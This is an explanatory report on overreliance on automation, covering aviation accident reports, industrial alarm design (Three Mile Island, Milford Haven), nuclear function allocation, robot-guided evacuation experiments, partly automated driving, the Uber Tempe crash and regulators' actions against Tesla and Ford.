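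Private pilots usually fly without a second pilot and with less training than airline pilots. In November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American safety group, warned them about relying too heavily on autopilots. Walsh (2026) reports in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* that the committee was concerned about controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. An autopilot can hide a build-up of ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor, and some autopilots have no terrain data. The committee recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand and know how to disconnect the autopilot quickly.

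The committee estimates that about 40 such accidents happen in a typical year and that roughly half are fatal. These figures cover all causes, including wire strikes and flying into cloud without preparation, so they do not show how many accidents involved an autopilot. The committee also credits better cockpit technology with reducing this kind of accident overall. Its warning is sensible, but it is not a reason to fly without automation.

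### What accident reports can establish

Accident reports are most reliable about what the machines did and what information was available. The Air France recorders held 1,300 parameters, and investigators could work out to the second when each stall warning sounded. But the recorders did not store the speed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying, so the BEA had to estimate it.

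Investigators find it much harder to establish what people were thinking. The BEA listed several possible reasons why the pilot flying kept raising the nose, including stress, a wish to climb out of the cloud and too many demands on his attention, but it could not choose between them. Survivors' accounts may also be wrong. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found a difference of about a mile, but the GPS was probably more than ten miles out by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems, but it could not tell whether he had misread, misremembered or invented the comparison.

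Hindsight also makes cues look clearer than they were. Readers of the Royal Majesty report know that the ship was off course, so the letters "DR" and the unconfirmed buoy seem like obvious warnings. But the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected it, and took it as evidence that the GPS was right. The BEA tried to limit this problem by asking whether another crew in the same position would probably have done the same.

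Answering that question requires evidence from flights that did not crash, which most accident reports lack. If a report finds that a crew skipped a check, the omission may have caused the accident, or crews may skip that check on most flights without harm. The Air France investigation is unusually useful because the BEA also studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft stayed within its safe limits.

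The BEA found no sign that any of those 13 crews had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Failing to use it therefore cannot by itself explain the loss of Air France 447, although using it might have prevented the accident. The stall warning also tended to surprise the crews. Air France 447 differed most clearly from the other flights in that the pilot flying kept raising the nose.

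The pilots of a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM also pulled the nose up sharply after ice blocked their probes, and the stall warning sounded several times. But they responded by pushing the nose down, and their altitude changed by less than 600 feet. This suggests that the response to the stall warning mattered more than the initial mistake, though the evidence comes from only one flight.

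Thirteen recoveries are also too few to show that the danger was small. Even if one crew in five lost control in this situation, 13 crews in a row would recover about 5% of the time. The BEA could study only flights with usable records, and it complained that crews often reported such incidents too vaguely, or too late for investigators to obtain the cockpit voice recording.

Poor reporting can let a fault reach the next crew. On the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same false sensor reading. They had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit with them, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and reached their destination. Their report did not mention the stall warning or how they had regained control, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned how serious the fault was.

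In 2026 the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, a report requested by Congress, argued that the aviation workforce makes an integral and measurable contribution to safety. It called for better data on that workforce and for studies of successful performance as well as hazards. Such work could supply the missing comparison for faults that show up in flight data, such as a sudden loss of airspeed. It would help less with routine checks, because when the airspeed is correct, flight data don't show whether the pilot looked at it.

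## Alarms and overreliance in process control

Most chemical plants and power stations can stop, unlike an airliner in flight, so their designers can let machines shut a plant down when it becomes dangerous and rely on operators mainly to prevent the danger. How well operators can do that depends on how accurately their instruments and alarms show the plant's condition.

### How a control room divides the work

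The tank's sensor, controller and valve form a control loop. A large plant may have thousands of these loops to control levels, temperatures, pressures and flows, and they handle ordinary variation without human help.

If a control loop fails or meets too large a disturbance, the reading drifts until it sets off an alarm, and the operator has to find the cause and act. If the reading reaches a second limit, a protection system shuts down that part of the plant. A tank might have a target level of 60%, an alarm at 80% and a protection system that closes the inlet at 95%. If the tank holds 40 cubic metres and gains 2 cubic metres an hour, the operator has three hours between the alarm and the shutdown.

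Engineers normally give the protection system its own sensors, so that one stuck sensor cannot disable both the control loop and the protection. The system often has three sensors and shuts the process down when at least two indicate danger, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

Operators handle whatever is left, including faults that no designer foresaw. A shutdown may also leave them with urgent work. A nuclear reactor, for example, keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and someone or something has to keep cooling it. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of more than 8,000 displays and controls in a nuclear control room, including over 1,000 alarm tiles, the small panels that light up when something is wrong.

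### How nuclear regulation allocates functions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews how a plant's designers divide work between people and machines. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation* calls a 1983 NRC guide some of the earliest guidance on the subject for nuclear plants. NRC reviewers now use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)*, whose third revision dates from 2012.

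Applicants start with a safety goal and break it down into functions, such as removing heat from the reactor, and then into systems, components and human actions. They choose a level of automation for each function and give a technical reason for the choice. From least to most automated, the levels are manual control, shared operation, operation by consent (the machine acts when a person tells it to), operation by exception (the machine acts by itself except in specified situations) and full automation.

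The NRC accepts automation where a response must be very fast, very precise or often repeated. It wants people to handle functions that need knowledge and judgement, and functions that keep them aware of the plant or prevent boredom. If a pump stops and the plant needs a response within seconds, the response should probably be automatic, because operators are unlikely to recognise the problem and act in time.

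An average response time is a poor basis for deciding whether to leave a safety action to operators. Suppose a reactor needs extra cooling water within ten minutes of a fault, and crews in a simulator take six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two. If their times follow a normal distribution, about one crew in 44 will be too late. As a general rule, Britain's nuclear regulator expects designs to need no human intervention for about the first 30 minutes after a fault.

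NUREG-0711 also requires applicants to count monitoring each automatic function, noticing when it fails and taking over as operator duties. Applicants must then consider operators' total duties, which may be too much together even if each looks reasonable alone. This is a sensible guard against leftover allocation. But the guide gives no method for weighing its reasons for an allocation against each other, and its aim of using human strengths and avoiding human limitations is close to the Fitts list.

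### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. It opened correctly when the pressure rose but did not close when the pressure fell. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and in the first 100 minutes water equal to more than a third of the cooling system's capacity escaped. The reactor core partly melted.

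A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut and did not heed other indications that it was open. The same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and the plant had installed the light in response. But the light could not reveal a stuck valve, because it looked the same whether or not the valve had closed.

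As with the tank's stuck sensor, the operators needed to check the light against something that depended on the valve's actual position. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, a sign of escaping steam, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and the operators were used to high temperatures there.

At Three Mile Island, the protection system started emergency cooling automatically. The operators then cut it back because they saw a high water level in the pressuriser and wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water. Other investigators therefore attributed the accident to operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on, but argued that operator error did not explain the fundamental causes. It also found that the operators' training had left them unprepared.

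The operators relied too much on the light, but "overreliance" is an incomplete explanation unless it includes what the light appeared to show. The NRC later required plants to give operators a direct indication of whether such valves are open or closed, which addresses the cause better than a reminder to be vigilant.

### Milford Haven and alarm floods

A similar fault contributed to an explosion at a refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm that morning started a fire and disturbed several units, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Staff shut most of them down but tried to keep operating the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

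A control valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid until it overflowed through the pressure relief system into the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system was not designed for so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, some five hours after the trouble began.

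At Milford Haven the operators also had far too many alarms. Investigators counted 275 in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two operators had split them evenly, each would have had less than five seconds to read and understand an alarm and decide what to do. The HSE also found that the displays gave no adequate overview of the process. An overview that compared flows might have shown that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving.

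A flood like this can consist mostly of true alarms. A blocked outlet can raise the level in one vessel, lower it in the next and disturb the pressure in both, and each change sets off its own alarm. Designers often add alarms one at a time, and each may be reasonable by itself. The operators at Milford Haven missed what mattered because they were overloaded, so calling them complacent would be a mistake.

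Several organisations have since published limits on alarm rates. The best known are in guide 191 from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, and in the American standard ISA-18.2, whose international counterpart is IEC 62682. ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator. It treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is commonly called a flood, and the rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that threshold. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time above the threshold.

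The average is a weak measure by itself, because a plant that had 275 alarms in 11 minutes and none for the rest of a fortnight would meet it easily. The limit on floods is more useful, but at 1% of the time it still allows about seven hours of flooding a month. These limits also apply only to how often alarms sound, so a plant can meet them all even if most of its alarms are false.

### Answering an alarm and trusting its silence

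The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways in which people depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work when it is silent. (This is narrower than the general sense of "reliance", which is leaving a task to a system.) The tank operator complies with the high-level alarm if she goes to look when it sounds, and relies on it if she doesn't check the level while it is silent.

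False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and missed faults should mainly reduce reliance. An operator can also be right to have much more confidence in an alarm's silence than in its sound. Suppose that an alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds in 1% of checks when there is no fault, and that one check in 1,000 involves a fault. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will detect 99 of them. It will also sound in 1% of the other 99,900 checks, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or 9%. In general,

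chance that an alarm is real = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*],

where *p* is the share of checks that involve a fault, *d* is the share of faults that the alarm detects and *a* is the share of fault-free checks in which it sounds. The alarm is silent in the other 98,902 checks, and there is a fault in only one of them.

When ten alarms in eleven are false, an operator can reasonably expect the next one to be false, but ignoring it may still be a serious mistake. If a check costs £20 and an unattended fault costs £100,000, each ignored alarm costs about £9,000 on average. She should answer every alarm if she has time to make the checks and an unattended fault costs more than about 11 times as much as a check.

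In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be real. An operator who did the same, expecting 9% of alarms to be real but unable to tell which, would answer 9% of them and deal with only about nine faults in 99.

A less sensitive alarm could then protect the plant better. Suppose engineers raise the alarm's threshold so that it detects only 90% of faults but sounds in just 0.1% of fault-free checks:

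| In 100,000 checks with 100 faults | Original alarm | Less sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Times the alarm sounds | 1,098 | 190 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 47% |
| Faults dealt with if she answers every alarm | 99 | 90 |
| Faults dealt with if she answers only the share that are real | 9 | 43 |

The less sensitive alarm is better for an operator who responds as Bliss's participants did. An engineer who tests only the equipment would choose the original alarm, which is better for an operator who answers every alarm.

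A second source of information may make this choice unnecessary. If an independent, equally accurate instrument also indicates a fault, the chance of a real fault rises from 9% to about 91%. A second alarm connected to the same sensor would add no information.

Compliance and reliance are less separate in practice than in their definitions. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested 32 students in 2007 with an aid that produced either many false alarms or many misses. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both. Statistically, false alarms are a poor reason to trust an alarm's silence less, because an alarm that sounds too readily seldom misses a fault. But people seem to treat an alarm that often goes off for nothing as generally unreliable.

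False alarms don't always make professionals ignore real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined almost 500 conflict alerts at American air traffic control centres in 2009, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring the true ones. The controllers could see the aircraft on radar and had often acted before the alert sounded. A plant operator whose only evidence of a fault is the alarm can't act before it sounds.

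### Recent experiments in simulated emergencies

The NRC has been testing how automated procedures affect people in a simulated control room. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, report series 2022-11) describes two experiments in which students followed emergency procedures with automation that was right about 90% of the time. The researchers told the students that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect. The students also had to watch 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20%.

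In the first experiment, 45 students worked through 25 steps under two arrangements. In one, the automation needed their approval, and in the other it went ahead unless they overrode it within a set time. They responded faster under the second arrangement, averaging 7.3 seconds rather than 8.8, but felt more rushed. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to object may have added to the load. The experiment reported speed but not accuracy, so some of the faster responses may have been to wrong advice.

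Students' trust ratings hardly differed between the arrangements. They averaged in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84, which the researchers interpreted as too little trust in such reliable automation. That interpretation is doubtful because a questionnaire score is not an estimate of how often a machine is right, so it cannot be compared directly with the machine's reliability.

In the second experiment, 31 students worked through 45 steps with automation that always needed approval. They noticed only 58% of the gauges that fell too low, although they rated their workload as very low. This suggests designers should not assume that an operator with an easy main task has attention to spare for other equipment. However, the experiment had no group without automation, so students might have missed as many gauges working by hand.

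The experiment provides less evidence about overreliance. It reports a measure of "automation dependence", meant to show how often students followed the automation's recommendation. But for the checking steps, the formula adds up correct approvals and correct rejections, so it measures accuracy. The students averaged 94% on 17 checking steps, or just under one error each, and the automation was wrong on two of those steps. They could have reached that average by rejecting all the wrong advice and making their errors elsewhere, or by accepting nearly half of the wrong advice.

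Using students as participants is another limitation. Lin and colleagues compared results from the same research programme and found that 30 expert operators and 71 students rated their workload similarly, at about 28 and 31 out of 100. This gives some support for using students to study workload, although the experts had analogue controls and the students had touchscreens. It doesn't show that the two groups would check automation equally well, and that question remains open because the experiment with licensed nuclear operators is disputed.

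### AI advice in the control room

Lin and colleagues list supporting decisions, detecting faulty sensors and predicting maintenance needs among the possible uses of AI in conventional reactors. Nuclear operators have started with less critical work. At Diablo Canyon in California, Pacific Gas and Electric introduced a generative AI system to search the plant's technical documents, not to control the reactors.

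In 2025 Honeywell and TotalEnergies announced a trial at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, of software that predicts trouble before an alarm sounds and advises operators what to do. Earlier warning is valuable, but to judge such a system a company would need to know how many upsets it misses and how many false warnings it gives, as well as how early the true ones come. Serious upsets are rare, so most warnings from even an accurate predictor may be false.

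AI could help most in an alarm flood, by replacing 275 messages with one explanation. But an operator who had no time to read the messages couldn't check the explanation either. If it were wrong, she could easily make a commission error by acting on it. Asking her to open the underlying readings first might not prevent this, because some students running the simulated life-support system opened all the readings they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

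The explanation also depends on what data the software uses. At Milford Haven, a system that accepted the valve's indicated position would have reported an open outlet, just as the control system did. A system that compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out could have reported that the outlet was blocked, if the plant had working meters on both pipes.

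## Overreliance on robots and partly automated vehicles

Pilots and plant operators spend years learning the systems they supervise. Someone who buys a car that steers itself, or meets a robot in a corridor, usually has no such training and has to guess what the machine can do from its appearance, its name and its behaviour so far.

### A robot guide in a simulated fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers were mostly students who thought they would follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey and read an article. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It led 13 participants efficiently to the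 room and took another 13 by a roundabout route, going into the wrong room and circling twice.

After the participant closed the conference room door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

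Another 16 people took part in follow-up tests with robots that performed worse. Some heard an experimenter say that the robot had broken down. For six others, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room blocked by furniture. Two of the six followed its directions, two stayed beside it and two left by the marked exit. Robinette told R&D World (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016) that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit.

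Thirteen people are too few to show that the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference, but a very large effect is unlikely. The researchers had expected one because, as *The Development of Overtrust* explains, people in their earlier virtual tests had not followed a faulty robot. The paper suggests that a sense of real danger may increase trust, or that people may shift responsibility to the robot.

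The result has other possible explanations. The researchers thought the robot might have become an "authority figure". The experiment may have given it some of that authority, since the participants had agreed to take part in a study and their first instruction was to follow the robot.

Participants may also have doubted that the fire was real. In the presentation *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, Wagner, one of the researchers, reports that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. If they thought the smoke was part of the study, they would have seen no risk in following the robot. Wagner also reports that few participants noticed the exit sign, because they were focused on the robot. Those who missed the sign did not weigh the robot's advice against it, although they knew the way they had come in.

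It is also unclear whether the 26 participants in the main test made a mistake, because the robot was directing them to an exit. The dark room is a better test of overtrust, but only six people faced it. The main test had no group without a robot, so it can't show how many people would have used the marked exit without one.

### Later tests of robot guides

A later experiment by some of the same researchers found similar obedience. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people. A robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed. The result supports the finding that people follow robot guides, but the experiment did not test whether they follow one that has just made mistakes.

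A virtual experiment did test that. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes how remote participants met either a robot that led them all the way to an exit or a series of robots that pointed the way. Some had seen a robot make mistakes earlier, and some saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table gives the share who followed the robots:

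| What participants had seen | One robot led the way | Several robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake but no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd but no mistake | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led, an earlier mistake reduced the share of participants who followed by 15 percentage points, and a fleeing crowd reduced it by 30. People in a real fire would often have others to copy, but those in the 2016 experiment had none. However, participants in a virtual fire know they cannot be burned, so these percentages may not apply to real buildings either.

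*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual-reality test designed to limit the influence of the laboratory's authority on participants. Before a simulated gunman starts shooting, the robot tells participants that they may go anywhere and use any exit. In one condition, the robot shuts down when the shooting starts, to show what people do without its advice. The paper does not report how many people followed the robot.

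In a field experiment described in *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. They did not know they were in an experiment. Three of 16 individuals and 10 of 14 groups let the robot in. When it said it was delivering food, 16 of 21 individuals did so. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had helped it anyway.

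This study is better evidence that people take risks for a robot outside the laboratory, but it does not show that they trust robots more than they should trust a stranger at the door. Students often hold doors open for strangers, and the study did not test how they responded to a person asking for the same favour.

### Who has to watch the road

With partly automated cars, many more people have to supervise a machine. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the car industry's standard levels of driving automation, from 0 (manual driving) to 5 (full automation). The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters most for overreliance. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and the system. At level 3, the system does this monitoring under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At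 level 4, the car can also bring itself to a safe stop, so nobody has to take over.

An automation level describes who is responsible, not how well the car drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are level 2 systems, even though they may go a long way without needing help. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, Guy Mangiamele, who runs a car-testing firm, praised Tesla's progress but guessed that its system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before getting something wrong. Someone who drives 30 miles a day would take about a month to cover 1,000 miles, which is long enough to form a habit of not watching the road.

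Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared level 2 with manual driving. They expressed differences in standard deviations, so that results from different measures could be combined:

| Outcome | Average difference with level 2 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
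| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road or other driving-related areas | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Doing other things, such as using a phone | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |

The result for gaze is the most reliable. It held in simulators and on real roads, and showed no sign of publication bias. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, where drivers may have been checking the automation, but drivers also looked more at things outside the car unrelated to driving.

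The result for other activities is weaker. Three simulator samples showed a large increase (0.76), while seven samples from real roads showed a small one (0.11) that chance could explain. There were also signs of publication bias. People may be more willing to pick up a phone in a simulator, where they can't be hurt.

The lack of a difference in workload is evidence that supervising a car is not simply easier than driving it. But when drivers had a second task in both modes, they rated manual driving as considerably more demanding. Automation may therefore make it easier to do something else at the same time, and this is the temptation designers need to worry about. In all but one of the workload studies, an experimenter also sat in the car, and few people use a phone while someone is studying their driving.

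### How drivers change over weeks of use

Long field studies avoid that problem by recording people in everyday driving. Vasta and Biondi summarise several of these studies, which had mixed results. Reagan and colleagues followed ten drivers for four weeks and found no overall difference in distracting activities between level 2 and manual driving. In the second part of the study, but not the first, drivers handled their phones more with the automation on. Noble and colleagues followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation active, the drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer in total, and were more likely to browse on a phone.

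Dunn and colleagues compared 30 owners of cars with level 2 systems with 120 people who had borrowed such cars for a few weeks. The owners did more visual and manual tasks and spent more time looking away from the road when the automation was on. The borrowers did about the same amount of both whether it was on or off. This fits the idea that drivers become less attentive with experience, but the owners chose to buy these cars and may have differed from the borrowers from the start. Reagan's study is better suited to showing a change because it followed the same people, but it had only ten drivers.

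### Taking back the wheel

The driver of a level 3 car is allowed to be reading when the car signals her to take over. Suppose the car is travelling at 70 miles an hour and detects a closed lane ahead. An alarm sounds, and the driver looks up, puts down her phone and gets her hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals. She then has to work out why the alarm sounded, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm to the driver's first braking or steering.

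In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers needed an average of about 2.7 seconds to resume control from an automated system. A car at 113 km/h travels about 85 metres in that time. The averages for different test conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device, and responded faster in urgent situations or if they had already experienced a takeover.

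Drivers also vary widely in how long they take to resume control. In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton let 26 people in a simulator take over at their own pace. With nothing else to do, they took a median of 4.6 seconds, with a range of 2 to 26. When they were reading, the median rose to 6.1 seconds, with a range of 3 to 21. These were not emergencies, so the slowest drivers might have been quicker if they had seen danger. International rules for level 3 lane-keeping systems normally require the car to give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins an automatic stop. That is enough for most drivers, but the slowest in this experiment took longer.

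Drivers who take over from an automated system may not fully control the car at first. In a 2014 experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Getting drivers to respond faster doesn't necessarily help. Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' warning acted sooner than those given seven, but generally took over less well.

The driver of a level 2 vehicle may get no alarm, because she is expected to notice problems herself. Takeover times measured from an alarm therefore leave out noticing the problem, which is the part of the task an inattentive driver is most likely to fail.

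### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was meant eventually to drive by itself, but during tests an employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | Event |
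|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It changes the classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognises that a collision is likely and delays any braking for one second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | An alert sounds, and the system begins to slow the car |
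| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software was not designed to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time it changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The company had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

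These choices left the operator as the main protection against a mistake by the software. For most of the last six seconds before the crash, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. When she looked up, she had one second left, well below the average takeover time, and the system alerted her only a fifth of a second before impact.

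Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. In the autumn of 2017 it removed the second, so the remaining operator had to watch the road, check messages on a screen and mark events for later review. The NTSB criticised the change for removing a layer of safety.

It is uncertain how much a second operator would have helped. In Skitka's experiment with students, pairs missed as many failures as people working alone. But a colleague in the next seat could have seen the phone and objected, which is easier than spotting a rare hazard. Uber also filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings. After the crash, the company went back to two operators and began monitoring their attention in real time.

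The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

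### Tesla and Ford before regulators

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more warnings to drivers. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In 59 of 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 for at least ten seconds.

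NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that allowed drivers to do so much. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes continued in updated cars. In both cases, NHTSA treated inattention as something a manufacturer should foresee and design for. It later began investigating Full Self-Driving too, in 2024 over crashes in poor visibility and in 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights.

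Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, while a camera checks where they are looking. NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024 after two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using the system hit stationary vehicles at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. It expanded the inquiry to about 129,000 cars in January 2025. NHTSA reported that above 62 miles an hour the system was designed not to respond to some stationary objects, in order to avoid false detections. Uber had made a similar choice before the Tempe crash, accepting slower braking in return for fewer false alarms. A driver who has only seen BlueCruise slow smoothly behind moving traffic may not realise that it can ignore a stationary object. Drivers therefore most need to pay full attention at the speeds that leave them least time to act.

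Regulators have also acted on what companies tell drivers. In December 2025 a California judge found that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and Tesla changed its marketing in the state soon afterwards. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against Tesla's supervised system unless the company disabled its ability to exceed speed limits. It also reports a survey, paid for by a brake maker, in which 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. Two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The survey measured opinions, not crashes, but it shows that the industry knows about the problem.

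### Juries and the accelerator

American juries have reached different verdicts about Autopilot. Two California juries decided in Tesla's favour in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had reached for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, and his car went through a junction and hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle. One of them, Naibel Benavides Leon, died. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

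The Key Largo driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. But he testified that he had expected the car to brake for obstacles, and the jury held both him and Tesla responsible.

In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot. This finding makes it doubtful that the crash happened because the system failed to stop or because the driver trusted it too much, though someone who knew only that the driver had been using Autopilot might have blamed either.

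A driver may press the accelerator because they mistake it for the brake, want to go faster, or believe that the car will still stop for an obstacle, and only the last would be overreliance. To identify the reason, investigators need to know what the driver did with both pedals and the steering wheel, which functions were still active, what warnings the car gave and, if a camera recorded it, where the driver was looking.

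Overreliance can also cause a crash when the automation is off. Carscoops reports that Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, bent down to pick up his phone because he wrongly assumed that his Tesla was driving itself. The car veered into oncoming traffic, and he suffered broken bones and a concussion. This was mode confusion, and his years of using the system probably made the assumption feel safe. NHTSA's reporting rules cover crashes in which a level 2 system was active within the 30 seconds before the crash. A count based on these rules could leave out a crash like Shanahan's but include one that a driver caused by pressing the wrong pedal.

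### Robotaxis and remote staff

Robotaxis have no driver who could become inattentive. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, estimated that over 56.7 million miles the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but even a 39% reduction would be large. The study compared the cars with ordinary drivers, not with attentive drivers using partial automation.

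People still help driverless cars from a distance. When a Waymo car is unsure, for example about whether a road is closed, it sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at its camera images and answers or suggests a path. The car still does the driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

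These workers don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, because they become involved only when a car requests help. But they depend on the car to detect when it needs help. If its software makes a mistake without registering any uncertainty, as Uber's did for several seconds in Tempe, the car will not send a request and nobody may be watching. A worker who does get a request has to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in up to half an hour early to avoid starting so unprepared.

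A remote worker can also introduce an error. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's warning signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. This reverses the usual commission error, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice.

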